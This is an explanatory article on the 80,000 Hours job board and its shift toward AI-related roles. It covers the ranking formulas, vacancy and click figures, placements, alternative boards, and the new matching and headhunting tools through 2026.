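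The decision changed the board less than it changed the website. Writing an article about factory farming takes time that a writer could spend on AI, but listing a job at a charity in that field takes very little. Staff therefore kept listing jobs in other areas but set a higher bar for them. Barnes wrote on the forum that the higher bar mostly affected global health, animal welfare and climate change, and mainly meant spending less time looking for new employers and assessing borderline jobs. For global health and animal welfare, staff could rely on GiveWell and on Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, to point them to good employers. Barnes interpreted the AGI focus broadly to include biosecurity, nuclear security and work on effective altruism itself. Barnes's breakdown of the biosecurity roles posted in 2025 totals 287.

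A forum user called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep the old organisation and launch the AI work under another name, arguing that smaller projects could not quickly replace 13 years of refinement, trust and search rankings. A staff member replied on the organisation's forum post that they had considered a separate website. The staff member said they still had to decide how to use their existing staff and site, and that the site did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Rocky's objection applied less to the job board, which still listed vacancies outside AI in 2025.

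### Highlighted roles and the ranking formulas

Barnes made AI jobs easier to notice. In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that the board now had tags for highlighted roles, the listings staff consider especially important, and readers can filter for these. The organisations page, which used to show the top employers in each problem area, now focused on those with promising jobs for making AGI go well, including some in biosecurity.

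Readers can sort the list in four ways. "New" orders jobs by the day they went up, and "Closing" by deadline. The other two combine a job's age with a rating from staff, using a formula that 80,000 Hours adapted from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. For "Recent Ranked" it is:

score = (rating + 1) / (age in working days)^1.8 × 1,000

"Ranked" uses an exponent of 1.1 instead of the 1.8 in "Recent Ranked", so a job's score falls more slowly as it ages. Doubling a job's age divides its score by about 2.1 in "Ranked" and about 3.5 in "Recent Ranked". Multiplying by 1,000 just makes the numbers easier to read.

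Suppose staff rated a six-working-day-old job 9 and a two-working-day-old job 1. "Recent Ranked" scores them about 397 and 574, so the newer job comes first despite its low rating. "Ranked" scores them about 1,393 and 933, so the older job comes first. Someone who checks the board every day loses little by using "New", but someone who visits once a month would probably do better with "Ranked" if they trust the staff's judgement.

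Staff tried other ranking methods in late 2025 and found that the existing one performed best, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. They did not say how they measured performance. If they counted clicks, the test would have favoured jobs that readers already wanted, which may not be the ones staff consider most important.

### More clicks with less staff time

The board had been growing quickly for years before the AGI decision. The first two columns of figures below come from 80,000 Hours, and the last is the second divided by the first.

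| Year | Vacancies published | Vacancy clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Vacancies tripled over the period, and clicks grew more than sixfold. Some of the growth in clicks must have come from a larger audience. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, and its newsletter grew from about 171,000 subscribers at the end of 2021 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But clicks rose more than fourfold over those three years, while subscribers rose 3.3-fold and website visits 2.3-fold, so the board itself probably improved too.

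These figures also suggest that the board received more clicks in earlier years than the 2022 advertisement for a head of the board indicated. The advertisement put clicks at "over 10,000" a month, but the table gives an average of about 18,500 a month for 2021. Given the 32% growth reported for 2020, the board would have had about 9,000 a month in 2019, well above the 5,000 that the advertisement implied. The longer list in 2019 may therefore have brought in more clicks after all. 80,000 Hours warns that some of its figures differ from those in past reviews because it has changed its tracking methods.

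In the two years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours more than halved the staff time needed to run the board while clicks doubled, so clicks per hour of work more than quadrupled. The organisation credited automation and a better site for users. It did not give the number of hours or list the tasks it had automated, though one example is the use of language models to summarise job descriptions. Clicks and hours do not measure how carefully staff screen jobs, so it is unclear whether screening has become less careful.

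### What the placements show

80,000 Hours had heard of only a few placements by the end of 2018. By mid-2025 it knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity on the board and obtained it during 2024, and another 40 who had done so in 2025. The opportunities include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. On its donations page, 80,000 Hours names several employers where people found work through the board, including the AI safety organisations GovAI, Redwood Research, Constellation and METR, as well as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

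Staff thought the true number of placements could be up to three times the known total, because they hear of many cases late or never. In 2024 there was one known placement for about every 6,800 clicks, or one for about every 2,300 if the true number was three times as high. These rates don't measure an applicant's chances, since one person can click on dozens of listings without applying for any.

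80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements, some of which may date from before 2025. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the job board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. The median organisation rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applications, the same as in 2024.

The survey responses are better evidence than clicks because they come from the people doing the hiring. But half the organisations gave no usable answer on top candidates, and those that did may have relied on the board most. The survey also found that the board was sending more weak candidates than in 2024, possibly because its audience had grown. In mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had cut back on advertising after concluding that its ads were not attracting promising users cheaply enough.

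As with the first placements in 2018, some of these people might have found the same advertisement elsewhere, and the counts do not measure how many. Even when someone got a job because of the board, the employer would usually have hired somebody else otherwise. The gain then depends on the difference between the two candidates and on what the person hired would otherwise have done.

80,000 Hours applied a stricter test to its headhunting service, which recommends candidates to employers. From its 2024 searches, it identified 14 hires of candidates who had not applied by another route and whom the employer was not otherwise considering. A similar test for the board would mean asking new employees whether they would have heard of the job elsewhere and employers how close the runner-up was.

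### How much AI safety hiring goes through the board

Before the 2025 decision, most jobs on the board were not in AI. The board averaged 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Those were about 15% and 23% of all vacancies. AI safety and policy roles received about 240,000 clicks in 2024, a quarter of the total, so readers were only slightly more likely to click on an AI job than on any other.

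A later count suggests further growth. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) used data from Barnes to analyse the AI safety and security jobs that the board listed between March 2023 and March 2026. If Zurek's categories match those of 80,000 Hours, the board listed roughly 120 such jobs a month from the start of 2025.

The jobs were at 540 organisations. Anthropic had 253 and Britain's AI Security Institute had 215, together about an eighth of the total. Six large AI companies, including Anthropic, had 645 between them. Almost half of those 645 required information security skills, and 37% required research skills. 80,000 Hours had noticed fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI over the year to early 2025, and more at Google DeepMind.

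These numbers count the jobs staff chose to list, and nobody knows how many suitable jobs they missed. In the two years to early 2025, nonprofits had the most AI roles for most of that time, but 80,000 Hours warned that this might only reflect its own position as a nonprofit that works closely with others.

Other organisations treat the board as the main public list. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working on AI Safety* says the course provider no longer maintains its own job board and recommends 80,000 Hours', which has a wider range. In 2026, however, the developer of a separate site for AI safety and governance jobs posted *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, asking forum users which employers to track and how to handle borderline roles.

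But Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in effective altruism, and about 20% of junior ones, happen without a public advertisement. These are guesses, though Barnes sees a lot of hiring, and they do not cover AI safety separately. Employers also often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, yet few jobs for them appear on the board.

Fellowships are another large route into AI safety for junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026, more than the roughly 1,260 AI roles of all kinds that the board listed in 2024. The board also lists fellowships, so some of these people may have found theirs there. The board is probably the best single place to look for an advertised job in AI safety, but someone with 15 years' experience will probably hear of most openings through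 people they know.

### Dropping senior roles outside AI

Barnes went further in July 2026, deciding to limit listings in global health, animal welfare and climate change to early-career roles. This decision changed which jobs staff were willing to recommend, whereas the 2025 change had concerned how they spent their time. In the announcement, the job board manager wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected that year, and that experienced people could now expect to do far more good by working on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world dramatically. The decision did not affect listings in biosecurity, nuclear security, work on effective altruism or research on broad questions about humanity's future. To make up for some of the loss, staff also planned to relax their criteria slightly for early-career jobs in the three restricted areas.

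One objection was that some people are much better suited to work outside AI. Barnes replied that fit usually depends on the type of work, since every field needs people in operations, strategy and communications. That is reasonable for an operations manager but less convincing for an epidemiologist who has spent 15 years on malaria and would have to give up most of that expertise.

Barnes did not expect to lose many readers. Since the 2025 decision, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, and 8% only or mostly on others. The 88% is not directly comparable with the quarter of clicks that AI safety and policy roles received in 2024, because it counts users instead of clicks and may include biosecurity and other related jobs. The board was also promoting AI roles by the time of the newer figure, so the 88% is weak evidence of what readers would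 have chosen from a neutral list. If it is roughly right, though, the policy would redirect few people, because most users were already looking at AI jobs.

### Where the other jobs went

Barnes acknowledged that the decision could be wrong and made links to three other boards more prominent. One, Animal Advocacy Careers, specialises in animal welfare. Another belongs to Probably Good, a careers advice organisation that launched its board in May 2024 for people who want to do good but may never have heard of effective altruism. In the board's first week, Probably Good said it already listed more jobs in global health and development than 80,000 Hours did. It also planned to expand in areas such as climate change and mental health.

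The third, the EA Opportunities Board, originally listed internships, volunteering and part-time work. CEA took it over in early 2025. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026) explained CEA's decision in April 2026 to add full-time jobs. The board had about 7,900 visitors a month by July, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025. It includes most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles, and 48% of its visitors were not using other popular boards to find EA jobs, so a vacancy that Barnes's team selects can reach people who never visit 80,000 Hours.

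A Cambridge organiser asked why anyone should recommend more than one board when their listings overlapped so much. Probably Good suggested sending people interested in AI safety and policy to 80,000 Hours, those who wanted more traditional EA jobs to the EA Opportunities Board, and those open to a wider range to its own board. Barnes agreed, and said that 80,000 Hours chose roles for people who expected transformative AI within a few years. People who doubt that timeline now have good reason to start with another board.

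### Matching, chat and the board in 2026

The board's team launched a trial user portal in late 2025, with job recommendations and application tracking. The portal also includes AdvisorBot, a chatbot from the advising team that helps people explore jobs and prepare for a call with an adviser. The board's team prioritized the portal over clicks and missed its click target for the last quarter of the year.

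By August 2026 the board offered to show visitors opportunities matched to their background, and the menu included a "Personalised Chat" option. Barnes said in July that more features would follow at the end of the year. It is too early to tell whether matching leads to more placements than ordinary search. Matching could help most with weak applications, if it steers people away from jobs they have little chance of getting.

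Barnes still managed the board in August 2026. Bowerman, the board's former director, had become chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024. The board is now part of a career services team that also handles advising and headhunting, according to the organisation's May 2026 strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026). The team had 12 of the organisation's 50 staff at the start of 2026.

80,000 Hours has recently been hiring for its other services. None of the six roles it advertised in August was to work on the job board, according to De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. The organisation's undated hiring page, *Work with us*, lists no job board roles either, though it sends readers to the board for "hundreds of vacancies" elsewhere.

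Headhunting was growing quickly. In one quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. An AI system picked candidates from a database of more than 16,000 people, and a staff member then refined the list. The team had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. But about half the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the database, so the team could not have suggested them. The job board can reach such people because anyone can use it.
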